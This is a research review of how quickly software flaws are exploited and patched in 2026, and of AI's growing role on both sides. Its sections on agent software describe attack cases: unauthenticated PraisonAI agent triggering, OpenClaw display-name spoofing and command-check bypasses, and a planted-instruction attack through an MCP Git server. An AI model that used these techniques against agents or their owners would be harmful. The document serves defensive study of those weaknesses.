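Lbath and colleagues also measured when public exploit code appeared, since it should appear sooner if AI is making exploits easier to write. In 2026 the median was five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. However, criminals have no reason to publish their exploits, so they could still be writing them faster in private.

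### The flaws that attackers never use

All these measurements cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority. VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 CVE records published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. Rapid7 found that attackers had exploited 146, or 0.8%, of the flaws with high severity scores that were newly disclosed in 2025.

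In the first half of 2026, a new flaw had about a 0.6% chance of coming under attack within a month of publication. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days, out of around 35,000 new records, a total implied by VulnCheck's 1.4%. The 1.4% itself doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw, because many of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added have records from earlier years.

The ratio also fell because the number of CVE records grew quickly, which has little to do with attackers. It rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. VulnCheck's comparable counts of early attacks hardly changed, from 196 in 2024 to 194 in 2025. Many of the new records are only months old, and attackers will later exploit some of those flaws.

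Attackers have used about the same share of flaws found with the help of AI. VulnCheck checked 1,061 of these flaws against its list and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. The comparison is loose because most of the flaws are recent, but so far it gives no sign that AI finds flaws attackers especially want.

Attackers prefer software that is widely used, exposed and valuable to break into, so an agent that stores passwords and that anyone on the internet can reach is an attractive target. The share of flaws attacked in such software is probably well above the 0.6% average, though nobody has published a reliable figure for agents.

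### Attacks on agent software

VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products, compared with 14 in all of 2025. The products include OpenClaw, PraisonAI, the model server Ollama, and Langflow and n8n, which let users assemble agents and automated workflows on a screen. VulnCheck saw attacks on ten of the 28 flaws against its own decoys, which are real, vulnerable installations placed on the internet. The numbers are small, but a fourfold increase in the rate is hard to attribute to chance. Wider use of these products and closer attention from researchers could account for some of it.

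Attackers used two flaws from 2026 to break into the Langflow decoys and then collected credentials, which VulnCheck thinks were for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They also installed programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense and tried to move to other machines. When VulnCheck wrote its report, neither flaw was on CISA's list, so a company that used that list to decide what to patch first would have had no warning.

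The case with the most precisely known timing is PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs it from decoys that the security firm Sysdig runs. An older server program in PraisonAI had its password check switched off by default, so anyone who could reach the server could list its agents or start them by sending a message.

GitHub published the advisory on 11 May 2026 at 13:56 UTC. At 17:32 a scanner tried about 70 common addresses where servers tend to leak information. The same machine returned with a second set of requests aimed at AI agents, and at 17:40, three hours and 44 minutes after the advisory, it requested PraisonAI's list of agents without a password. When the advisory came out, the newest version in the main public library of Python packages was still vulnerable, so users who installed the software from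 there had no fixed version to install even if they read the advisory at once.

Clark calls this rapid exploitation, but the scanner only confirmed that the check was missing. It never sent the message that would have started the agents. Clark thinks it was listing vulnerable machines for someone to attack later. Under CISA's rules, the scan alone would probably not have put the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

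Even so, the scan matters to the owner of an agent, because one more request would have started the agents in PraisonAI. By contrast, an attacker who finds a flaw in a web browser still needs a working exploit, which may take days to build. The PraisonAI attacker could not have told the agents what to do, since the server ignored the content of the message and ran whatever workflow the owner had set up. An agent that answers questions might have run up a large bill from the model's provider, and the invoice agent could have made an unscheduled round of payments to the suppliers already in the queue.

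Clark reports that attacks or probes also began within hours of disclosure for recent flaws in Langflow, the programming notebook Marimo, and LMDeploy, which runs language models on a server. Sysdig chose which cases to write about, so they can't establish how soon attackers reach the typical flaw in agent software. But they show that a small user base offers little protection. PraisonAI had about 7,100 stars on GitHub, a modest following for an open-source project, and a scanner was searching for it the same afternoon its flaw was disclosed.

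The figure of under four hours is therefore not directly comparable with VulnCheck's 80 days or the PaperCut break-ins. Probes like the one against PraisonAI take almost no effort, and attackers can send them to the whole internet automatically. Attempted exploits come later, if at all, and many fail, as they did for a week with PHP2Shell. A break-in at a real company also requires that the company has the flaw, the attacker can reach it and nothing else blocks the attack. The time to the first probe is the safer deadline for patching, but estimating the harm from late patching requires the dates of break-ins, which are much scarcer.

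### Why faster exploit-building has not shown up

Researchers can now build exploits from patches in hours, yet the public records show no matching change in when attacks begin. This may be because attackers did not use AI on a large scale in the period the records cover, or because they used it in ways the records can't capture. Lbath and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough data to tell, and add that defenders may have kept up with the larger number of flaws.

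CVE records more than doubled in 2026, but attackers targeted about as many flaws in their first month as before, which supports the first explanation. If attackers had been running every new patch through an AI model, the number of different flaws under attack should have risen too, and VulnCheck's decoys would have recorded many of those attacks whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. Lbath and colleagues also found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

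But these data are already somewhat old. VulnCheck's count ends in June 2026, and the timing figures from Lbath and colleagues cover CVE records published up to mid-July. The PaperCut campaign and Google's account of exploit_agent both came later.

Even with newer data, a list of first attacks could miss what AI changed in the PaperCut case. The first break-in came four days after the company's warning, well within the normal range for CISA's list. The number of victims was unusual, but the whole campaign is a single entry on a list of exploited flaws. The agents also used two old Windows flaws, which would not change the timing figures because only the first attack on each flaw counts.

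The lists therefore show fairly well whether attackers are using more flaws, and up to the middle of 2026 attackers were not using many more. The lists are a poor guide to whether attackers are reaching more victims through the same flaws, which may be easier with AI than using more flaws because it takes only one working exploit and many copies of an agent. Counting victims in the first days after each patch, as GreyNoise did for PaperCut, would be a better test of this than recording the date of the first attack.

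## Zero-days: flaws attacked before anyone can patch

Developers can't patch a flaw they don't know about, so a zero-day threatens even users who install updates immediately, for as long as attackers can keep it secret.

Antivirus software rarely helps in the meantime, because it mostly recognises malicious files that its makers have already seen. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, say there is almost no defence against a zero-day attack. That overstates the problem for the invoice agent, because confirming new account numbers by hand would still work, but a company has to set up such a stopgap before it has any sign of trouble.

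### How long the secret lasts

Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million computers running Symantec security products to measure how long zero-day attacks lasted. Once a flaw became public, Symantec could identify malicious files that exploited it. The researchers looked for the same files in an older log of users' downloads. If a file appeared there before the flaw's disclosure, someone had been using the flaw as a zero-day. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days.

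The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days. The sample of eighteen flaws is small and leaves out any that never became public. The data also covered only four years, so the method could have missed some of the longest attacks.

Most of these attacks reached only a few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks using a flaw grew between twofold and 100,000-fold. An ordinary small company was therefore probably in more danger after disclosure, when it could usually install a patch, than during the long period when the flaw was secret. This holds only while attackers with zero-days prefer a few valuable targets.

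*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research institute RAND, examines zero-days from the attackers' side. It uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from an organisation it calls BUSBY. More than half of the flaws behind these exploits were still unknown to the public. The exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

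Building the exploit took little of that time. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and BUSBY's developers finished nearly a third of their exploits within a week. Ablon and Bogart found no feature that clearly predicted a long life, including the type of flaw and whether the source code was open, though their sample may have been too small to show one. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a group that wanted long-lived exploits did better to find its own.

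The study also produced the estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year. This estimate fits poorly with the lifetimes. At that rate, a stock would take almost five years to lose a quarter of its flaws, yet BUSBY's lost a quarter in a year and a half. The 5.7% is a median of yearly figures that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so some years were much worse. Some flaws may also have become public because their own finder published them, rather than because someone else rediscovered them.

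At the faster rate of BUSBY's early losses, about 4.6% of flaws would become known elsewhere during a 90-day embargo, rather than the 1.4% that the yearly figure implies. Ablon and Bogart's own median for 90-day periods was lower, at 0.87%. Even a 4.6% risk was reasonable before AI.

### Who buys zero-days, and for how much

Governments buy zero-days for espionage and police work, and so do the commercial surveillance companies that supply those governments. Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days under attack in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). They attributed 42 of the 90 to specific attackers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that surveillance companies were involved in 15 of those 42, overtaking state espionage groups for the first time. The Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count may not cover all zero-day attacks, and the count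 necessarily excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

Criminals haggle over flaws in their own market before developers know of them. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a study of this market by the security firm BI.ZONE. More is publicly known about brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and resell them, because some advertise what they will pay.

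| What the exploit breaks into | Top advertised offer | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense |
| Android phone | $5 million | Crowdfense |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million | Crowdfense |
| Safari browser | $3.5 million | Crowdfense |
| Chrome browser | $3 million | Crowdfense |
| Windows machine, with no action by its user | $1 million | Zerodium (older list) |

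SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reported the Crowdfense offers, and SecurityWeek reported Zerodium's, which is the closest figure here to a price for server exploits. A later article in ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, gives the same phone prices, so Crowdfense seems to have left them unchanged. SecurityWeek also reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised up to $20 million for a set of exploits that takes over a phone, for a customer in a country outside NATO.

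These are maximum offers, and few sales become public. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage saying that one research firm told RAND it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices. Reported offers also differ. Red Hot Cyber puts Crowdfense's top price for WhatsApp and iMessage at $8 million, while a newer broker, Advanced Security Solutions, offers at most $2 million for WhatsApp.

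Even an accurate price would be a poor measure of how scarce flaws are. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw has no price of its own. A buyer pays for the value of lasting access to a particular target, minus the costs of finding the flaw, combining it with others, keeping the exploit working and losing it over time. For a phone, the price rises both because the device holds its owner's messages and location and because breaking into it usually takes several flaws used together. The price alone does not show how much each factor adds.

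Bilge and Dumitras put the value of a new vulnerability at between $5,000 and $250,000 in 2012, so the top advertised price has risen at least 28-fold since then. Red Hot Cyber attributes the recent rise partly to demand and partly to devices becoming harder to break into. ForkLog adds that faster updates by Apple and Google shortened the life of exploits. That makes each exploit less valuable, but a buyer that needs constant access must buy replacements more often.

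None of these price lists, as reported, includes a category for AI agents, and there is no visible broker market for agent flaws. A broker could still buy an agent flaw privately, or as "enterprise software", which Crowdfense covers. The missing price is not evidence that such flaws are rare. PraisonAI shipped with its password check switched off, and an attacker has little reason to pay a broker for a mistake that a scanner can find. A prompt injection may not need a software flaw. Brokers are likely to become interested when important people keep their secrets in an agent that is hard to attack.

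### A zero-day exploit built with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page and got past two-factor authentication, which requires a second check besides the password.

The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that the script contained textbook-style explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had made up. Google has high confidence that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A more careful criminal would have deleted the comments, so other cases may have passed as human work.

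The group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, although The Next Web credits Google with stopping it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably hindered the attack. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, and a patch followed.

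The type of flaw is the most worrying part for agents. The developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it should have checked. Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, miss this kind of mistake because it doesn't cause a crash. A language model can read the code and detect that the exception defeats the check. The invoice agent's missing check is the same kind of flaw.

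The plan for a mass attack also differs from what Bilge and Dumitras saw. If criminals can find zero-days cheaply, they have less reason to save them for a few valuable victims, and small companies are no longer protected by being less valuable targets.

### More flaws, found by more people

AI is also helping defenders find flaws, and public records have grown enormously. Lbath and colleagues compared the CVE records of 2025 and 2026.

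| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (full year) | 2,290 (to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits going to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Share of scored records rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |

The monthly total nearly quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, three times the record it set in June, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

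Less than 3% of records credit an AI system, but most records do not name the tool used, so the true share is probably much higher. The share of credits going to first-time finders is better evidence of what changed. It fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped. Finding a flaw used to take years of practice, and many people with no record of finding one can now do it.

Many of the newly discovered flaws are old. From July to October 2026, researchers reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Most of that increase follows the growth in all records, and outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2% to 3% of flaws. Still, ten years is longer than the average exploit in the RAND study lasted, so some of these reports may have exposed zero-days that somebody was secretly using.

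Searching for flaws has also become cheap. For *The falling cost of a hack*, the security firm Xint tested publicly available models on a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was missing from their training data. No model could find it in May 2026. In July one found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for about $4. Xint sells this kind of testing, and it knew the flaw was there. An attacker without that knowledge would also pay for searches that find nothing. But even if 1,000 searches failed for each success, the total at September's price would be about $4,000, far less than any broker's offer for a Chrome exploit.

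A flaw in the engine is only part of such an exploit. In six days, the security firm XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a complete one that combined three Chrome flaws and ran code on Windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's researchers are experts, so their speed is better evidence about professionals than about the newcomers in the CVE records.

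Defenders may have gained more from this than attackers. The number of vulnerability records that developers publish about their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, against 1.6-fold for records from outside parties such as bug bounty programmes. Developers can search private code and fix what they find straight away, whereas a large share of the AI findings sent in bulk to outside maintainers remains unfixed.

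Attackers seem to be using more new flaws than in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). That is a rate of about 212 a year, two thirds more than in 2025. VulnCheck, whose data end in June, found hardly any growth in early attacks, so either the increase came in the summer or the two lists include different attacks.

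Google's analysts think the increase came from attackers concentrating on dangerous flaws that were already public, rather than from a large number of zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, suggests that criminals may find it easier to have AI compare patches than look for unknown flaws. If the analysts are right, prompt patching could have stopped most of the extra attacks so far.

### Whether the flaws will run out

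Researchers have disagreed for about 20 years about whether finding and fixing flaws could eventually make zero-days rare. Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that the supply of flaws was shrinking in mature software. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that it was shrinking in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited it for years. Lbath and colleagues review both results and treat the question as open.

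The disagreement is about how many flaws there are. If a program has 20 serious flaws and its developer fixes ten, an attacker has half as many left to find. If it has 2,000, fixing ten makes almost no difference, and attackers can study each patch for hints on how to attack anyone slow to install it. In the second case, finding flaws could do more harm than good unless users update quickly.

The rate of rediscovery gives a rough way to estimate the number of flaws. Suppose everybody draws flaws at random from the same pool. If others have a 5.7% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, they find 5.7% of the pool each year. With no new flaws, they would need about 12 years to find half. But Ablon and Bogart point out that people who hunt for private exploits may look for different flaws and use different methods from those who publish their findings. The overlap would then be low even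 if the pool were small.

Judging by the 2026 records, the pool of undiscovered flaws seems large. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws are running out in the code whose age they could determine, though some experts expect the surge to end once AI has searched all existing code. Stanislav Fort, a researcher at the security firm AISLE, says his team still finds zero-days in code that Anthropic's Mythos has already searched, including the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE competes with Anthropic at finding flaws, but anyone can look up its discoveries by their CVE numbers.

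Other evidence suggests that the pool of flaws is small. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks in October 2026, which would be very unlikely if they were choosing at random among thousands. Both observations can hold if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Searchers with similar models would keep finding the same easy flaws, while a better model or a different method would find ones they missed. Searchers at a given level of skill would then run out of flaws to find, until the next model found more. The supply would end for good only when the strongest available models stopped finding anything, and the 2026 records show no sign of that yet.

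Agent software is also unlikely to run out of flaws soon. OpenBSD's decline in flaws followed years of audits of code that changed slowly. Agents are new, and their developers keep adding tools and connectors, each of which can bring new mistakes. Developers can have a model search every version for flaws before release, but they have to keep doing so for as long as the code changes.

### What rediscovery does to a hoard

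A government that stockpiles zero-days is relying on nobody else finding them. Ablon and Bogart present the arguments for and against this policy. If others rarely find the same flaws, reporting one to its developer protects the public only modestly, because an adversary probably has different flaws. Critics respond that even a small chance of rediscovery is too much when the harm could be severe.

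Keeping zero-days secret becomes a worse bet as searching increases. An agency that held 100 zero-days and lost 5.7% a year to rediscovery would still have about 75 after five years. If rediscovery grew by a factor of 2.3, in proportion to the CVE records of 2026, the annual loss would be about 13% and the agency would have 50 left. If models found half of the remaining flaws each year, it would have three. Nobody has repeated the RAND study with recent data, so the present rate is unknown, and it surely differs from one program to another.

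d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, proposes a name for a zero-day in software that AI systems are searching heavily. Such a flaw is still secret, but its owner should assume that it is already "halfway to n", meaning on its way to becoming an n-day. d'Antoine, who works at the offensive-security firm Margin Research, argues that these exploits keep some value but that trading them has become riskier. A customer may pay for a flaw that a rival already has, or one that becomes public the following week. A researcher who finds a flaw with another company's AI tool may also have revealed it to that company.

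The effect should be strongest for popular software, since AI companies and the best researchers concentrate on it. Flaws in a widely used agent such as OpenClaw are therefore hard to keep secret. The invoice agent, with perhaps a few hundred customers, gets much less attention from honest researchers. A criminal who spends a few dollars searching its code might find a flaw and keep it secret for years, unless the developer runs the same search first.

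Shorter lives for zero-days are good for users if attacks stay the same, but attackers may start using each exploit more widely. An attacker who expects an exploit to last seven years has good reason to use it sparingly, because every attack risks revealing the flaw, while one who expects it to last two months loses little by attacking everyone at once. Users could therefore be exposed to unknown flaws for fewer days while the number of victims rises, and the new victims would include small companies with an invoice agent.

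## How long developers take to release a fix

Once a developer learns of a flaw, it has five jobs to do before customers have anything to install. In the invoice example, the researcher's report arrived on 3 September and version 3.1 came out on 20 October, 47 days later. The developer might have spent those days like this:

| Step | Days | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 11 | Reads the report, decides whether the flaw is real and ranks it against other work |
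| Reproduction | 2 | Sends version 3.0 a false invoice and watches it pay |
| Writing | 5 | Finds the code that recognises suppliers and adds the account number check |
| Testing | 14 | Confirms that version 3.1 rejects the false invoice and still pays genuine ones |
| Release | 15 | Prepares the update, the warning and the CVE record, and waits for the release date |

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a good patch as one that removes the flaw completely while changing only what is necessary. This is difficult because genuine suppliers sometimes change banks. If version 3.1 refused every new account number, it would block legitimate payments, and some customers would go back to 3.0.

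Triage time depends partly on how many reports describe real flaws. Lbath and colleagues note that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, the share was 97%. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports instead. Good reports can create more work, because a real report goes through all five steps while a false one ends at triage.

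### Three months for many suppliers, weeks for Chrome

The longest record of fix times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme run by the security company Trend Micro. The programme gives suppliers 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

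Those medians are so close to the deadline that many suppliers probably plan around it rather than work as fast as they can. The medians also leave out flaws that suppliers never fixed. In the latest quarter the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 flaws, too few to show that suppliers are falling behind.

None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system with finding the flaw. The steady medians therefore suggest that the surge in reports in 2026 has not yet delayed fixes for other flaws much, but they don't measure how quickly suppliers fix the flaws that AI finds.

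Developers of Google's Chrome browser fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. Those fixes may have been faster because the reports included better proof, or because the flaws were more serious or easier to fix. Chrome has a large paid security team, so its times are a poor guide to how quickly a small developer of agent software can fix flaws.

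Even Chrome's developers would struggle to meet the 30-day deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero are introducing. In 2026, more than half of the ordinary bugs that outsiders reported in Chrome took more than 30 days to fix. A typical supplier in the Zero Day Initiative's records would have to release fixes more than three times as fast to meet the deadlines.

### Reports that developers have not fixed

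These medians leave out many reported flaws because nobody has fixed them. Lbath and colleagues compared nine sets of reports by how they reached the code's maintainers.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 94% |
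| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, through the HackerOne platform | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated testing systems that predate language models. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, and Patch the Planet is a programme from the security firm Trail of Bits.

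Anthropic publishes the most detail about what happens after it reports a flaw. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629, or 12% of those reported.

Reports are also arriving faster than patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the 164 days between the two counts, the totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. These figures are rough because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates between the two dates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

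Anthropic also has a backlog. Its models have found 37,966 possible flaws, and the six security firms that check them have reviewed 6,376. The firms have confirmed 6,009 as real but passed only 1,862 on to maintainers. Anthropic calls human review the slowest part of the process.

The gap in the table has several possible explanations besides developers ignoring reports that arrive in bulk. One is the age of the reports. Suppose maintainers fix every flaw exactly 100 days after hearing of it, and a programme sends them 50 reports in January and 950 in October. In November only 5% of the flaws would be fixed, although all of them would be by the following February. Anthropic's programme has grown quickly, so many of its reports are recent, whereas Project Zero's were at least a month old, and most were much older, when its fixes were counted.

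False reports could account for some of the difference between Anthropic's two rows, since Anthropic warns that the reports it sent directly may include flaws that aren't real. But the outside firms rejected only about 6% of the findings they reviewed. If the unreviewed findings are roughly as reliable, false reports can't explain a drop from 25% to 5%. Severity may explain more, because Anthropic prioritizes the firms' reports on critical and high-severity flaws, and maintainers have good reason to fix those first.

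Anthropic's patch count is also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic counts only patches that came after it reported the flaw, but VulnCheck found several entries whose patches seemed to come earlier. The maintainer or another researcher may have found those flaws independently. Maintainers have also decided not to fix some real flaws, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the code.

From 2019 to 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, developers fixed only 26% of syzbot's reports within 90 days. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for slow fixes. To test whether bulk reporting itself slows fixes, researchers would have to send similar flaws to the same projects both in bulk and individually, and track them for equally long.

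Thousands of real flaws probably have no patch. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders pay for reviewing and patching rather than for finding more flaws. They also ask people who use AI to find flaws to report only those they have confirmed, and to include a proposed fix with each.

### Tool servers for agents

Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server provides tools, such as one that reads a database or fetches a web page, and runs them when the model calls them. Many MCP servers are small open-source projects.

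*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers. The researchers searched the US National Vulnerability Database up to February 2026, along with the public warnings and discussions of 100 popular servers. Developers had fixed 41 of the flaws, in an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 were still unfixed when the study ended, after being public for an average of 92.3 days.

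The 37-day average leaves out those 12. If their developers had all released fixes on the study's last day, the average for all 53 would have been about 50 days, so the real average must be longer than that.

These times are shorter than the three months at the Zero Day Initiative, but they are more dangerous. Shi and colleagues measured from the first public report, while the Initiative measures from a private one, so attackers could read about the flaws in their study from the first day. A scanner was looking for the PraisonAI flaw within four hours of its disclosure. Shi and colleagues also stopped counting when the developer changed the code, and users may have waited longer for a release containing the change.

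Neglect doesn't fully explain the delay. Shi and colleagues judged that developers had treated 33 of the 53 flaws as a high priority, and only three reports got no response. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code in three files, which is a lot for a volunteer to write and test.

Of the 53 flaws, 43 arose because the server passed outside text into a sensitive operation, such as a system command or a file path, without checking it properly. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, found poor input checking in 18 of 24 flaws. This only weakly confirms the pattern, because both groups searched public vulnerability records for the same period and probably counted many of the same flaws.

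Anthropic made this mistake in its own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server passed the model's text to Git unchecked, so an attacker who influenced the model through a planted instruction could run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic fixed the server in December 2025 by making it check the text first.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

A popular agent can get more security reports in a day than a small project gets in a year. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026, more than six a day. The advisories came in three waves of 73, 150 and 247, and the developers were still patching the first wave when the second began.

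OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, which attracted many researchers at once, so a high count of vulnerabilities doesn't prove that its code is unusually bad. The same few mistakes kept recurring, which makes the causes more informative than the total.

About a quarter of the advisories concerned the connectors that receive messages from services such as Telegram and Slack. Owners can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. Several connectors checked that list against names that users choose for themselves. If an owner allowed "alice" on Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone there could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent instructions.

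The mistake recurred because OpenClaw had 15 connectors, each with its own check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all flaws of this type. OpenClaw's automatic tests didn't catch the problem because they tested matching by name as a feature and confirmed that it worked.

The fix mostly involved deleting code, but on Telegram that would have locked out legitimate users whom existing lists identified by username. So the developers also wrote a tool that replaced each username with the account's permanent number. A fix for an agent may need similar extra work whenever it changes who can give the agent orders or what the agent remembers.

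Another 77 advisories concerned the part of OpenClaw that controls which commands the agent may run. It identified commands by their text, but the same command can take many forms. An attacker could split it across two lines, shorten an option or call it through another program. A patch for one form left the others open, so researchers could keep finding new ways around the same check.

Suwansathit and colleagues also combined three flaws, each rated moderate or high, to take complete control of the computer that runs the agent. A developer who fixes critical flaws first might therefore leave a moderate one for later without realising that it makes such an attack possible.

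### Fixes that leave the flaw open

Some fixes don't completely remove the vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank Li and Vern Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes were incomplete. Shi and colleagues found that four of the 41 fixes to the MCP servers, or 10%, left the flaw exploitable. With only 41 fixes in the second sample, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

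One example is Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into plain text. An attacker could trick the model into requesting a page on the server's private network, which outsiders can't normally reach. The developer added a check from another project that refused private addresses. A user then pointed out that the check had all the same loopholes as that project.

An incomplete fix can leave users worse off than a delay they know about. The patch shows attackers where to look, which is a premise of exploit_agent's design. Users who installed the patch believe they are safe and may remove their temporary protections. AI also makes incomplete fixes easier to find. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that AI agents tested on 1,507 known vulnerabilities also exposed 18 old patches that were incomplete.

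Developers can reduce the risk by also testing variations of the reported attack. For the invoice agent, they could try a false account number in an attachment, in a second invoice from the same supplier and in a reply to an earlier email. This testing takes time, so a shorter deadline could lead to more incomplete fixes.

### Patches written by AI

Language models have become much better at writing patches. In November 2025, the best system that Wei and colleagues tested fixed 53 of 230 real vulnerabilities, or 23%. A fix had to block the known attack without breaking the program's normal functions. By July 2026, models were fixing 80% to 84% of the vulnerabilities in PatchEval-Verified, a later version of the test, according to Lbath and colleagues. Changes to the test may account for part of the increase, but it is probably too large to have happened without better models.

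The 80% result came from an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Patches have also become cheap. In a separate test of 20 pairings of a model with a repair program, each pairing's average cost per successful patch was about $10 or less, and often under a dollar.

Maintainers accept many AI-written patches, though the published figures come from a few selected programmes. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. Maintainers also merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, which adapts existing fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel. Adapting a fix is easier than writing a new one, because a person has already worked out what needs to change.

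OpenAI's Defense Factory, which finds and patches flaws for partner organisations, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. The low rate is good evidence that the patches rarely break programs, since users would notice. It is weaker evidence that the patches removed the flaws, because a remaining flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

The time saved is smaller than these results suggest. In the invoice example, a model that wrote the patch instantly would cut five of the 47 days before release. To save more, the developer would also have to use AI for triage and testing. Lbath and colleagues found that AI systems can now check their own patches, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. In one test, a model's assessment of a patch matched a careful human reading in 85% of cases, which makes it useful for a first check but risky to rely on for the final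 check before release.

Flaws that involve the model's own output are harder to repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through something the model writes or decides, and 75 ordinary flaws from similar software for comparison. The 20 combinations fixed an average of 25.8% of the flaws involving model output and 36.6% of the ordinary ones.

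The gap varied a lot. The best combination, the repair program OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 54% of the flaws involving the model's output and 56% of the ordinary ones, so newer models may close the gap. But no combination fixed more than two of the seven flaws in which the model chose a tool or filled in the details of its request. Those flaws are the most similar to the ones an agent that pays invoices would have.

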